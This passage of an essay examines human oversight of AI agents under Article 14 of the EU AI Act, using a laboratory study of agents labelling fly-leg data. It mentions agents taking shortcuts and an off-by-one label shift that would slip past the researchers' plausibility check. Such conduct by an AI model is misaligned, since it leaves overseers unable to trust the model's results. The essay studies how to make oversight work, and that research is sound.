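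Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked the labels by looking at a graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This was a quick way to catch some serious errors. But the programming languages Python and MATLAB number items from zero and one respectively, so an agent that moved data between them could shift every label by one video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

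Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need four things. Article 14 covers them unevenly:

| Need | In the laboratory | In Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing that each fly must be measured separately | Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits |
| Observation | Seeing which flies the agent used | Overseers must be able to monitor the system and interpret its output, but the article doesn't specify which steps they should see |
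| Control | Setting the method and limits before the agent starts | Oversight must suit the system's autonomy, but the list doesn't mention setting limits in advance |
| Timely intervention | Correcting the labels before anyone relies on them | Overseers must be able to override, reverse or stop |

Passi and Singh argue that current products emphasise intervention, and sometimes control, and give too little attention to knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did. Giving people more information isn't enough. In one example they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The graph of the fly's legs was more useful because it showed one thing that had to be true if the analysis was correct.

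These are detailed examples from one laboratory, so they don't show how often agents take such shortcuts or how often scientists miss them. Because the scientists were experts who had set out to evaluate the agents, an employer can't assume that a recruiter with a hundred applications to process will look as closely.

### How much the law demands

One reply to Green is that a law can require the conditions people need to oversee a system well, instead of just requiring a person to be present. Green's own alternative, "institutional oversight", is similar. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency adopted the system.

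The AI Act includes some of these conditions:

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence and training | How much training, and whether anyone tests the result |
| Real authority | Overseers must have authority and be able to override the system | Whether managers discourage them from using it |
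| Enough time | Deployers must give overseers the necessary support | How many cases one person may review |
| Tested oversight | People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" | Whether the provider must test this with real users |
| Justification before use | Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess the effects on people's rights and describe their oversight | Whether there is evidence that the oversight works; no public approval is needed |

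Much of what the reply depends on, including training and authority, comes from Article 26, not Article 14. Someone who read only Article 14 could conclude that good software is enough. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers go further by deciding in advance who may halt an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result, and by making this part of people's jobs instead of adding it to a full workload.

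The biggest gap is that the Act requires providers to test their systems, but does not explicitly require them to test whether people can oversee those systems. Gaudeul and colleagues write that Article 14 needs "further operationalization", and the unfinished standard is an obvious place to do this. The standard could, for example, require the provider of a hiring tool to test recruiters on 200 applications whose correct outcomes experts had agreed on, including 40 that the tool had judged wrongly.

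The pass mark would have to count both wrong decisions that recruiters accepted and correct ones that they reversed, since a recruiter could correct 30 of the tool's 40 errors just by reversing three-quarters of all its decisions at random. The test could also include pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's gender, with each application in a pair given to a different recruiter, to measure any gender discrimination that remained after review.

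If recruiters failed such a test, the provider could change the display or the employer could allow more time for each case, and then they could repeat the test. If recruiters kept failing, the provider would have no good basis to claim that people could oversee the tool effectively. On Green's view, a public agency should not then be allowed to adopt it on the promise that a person will check.
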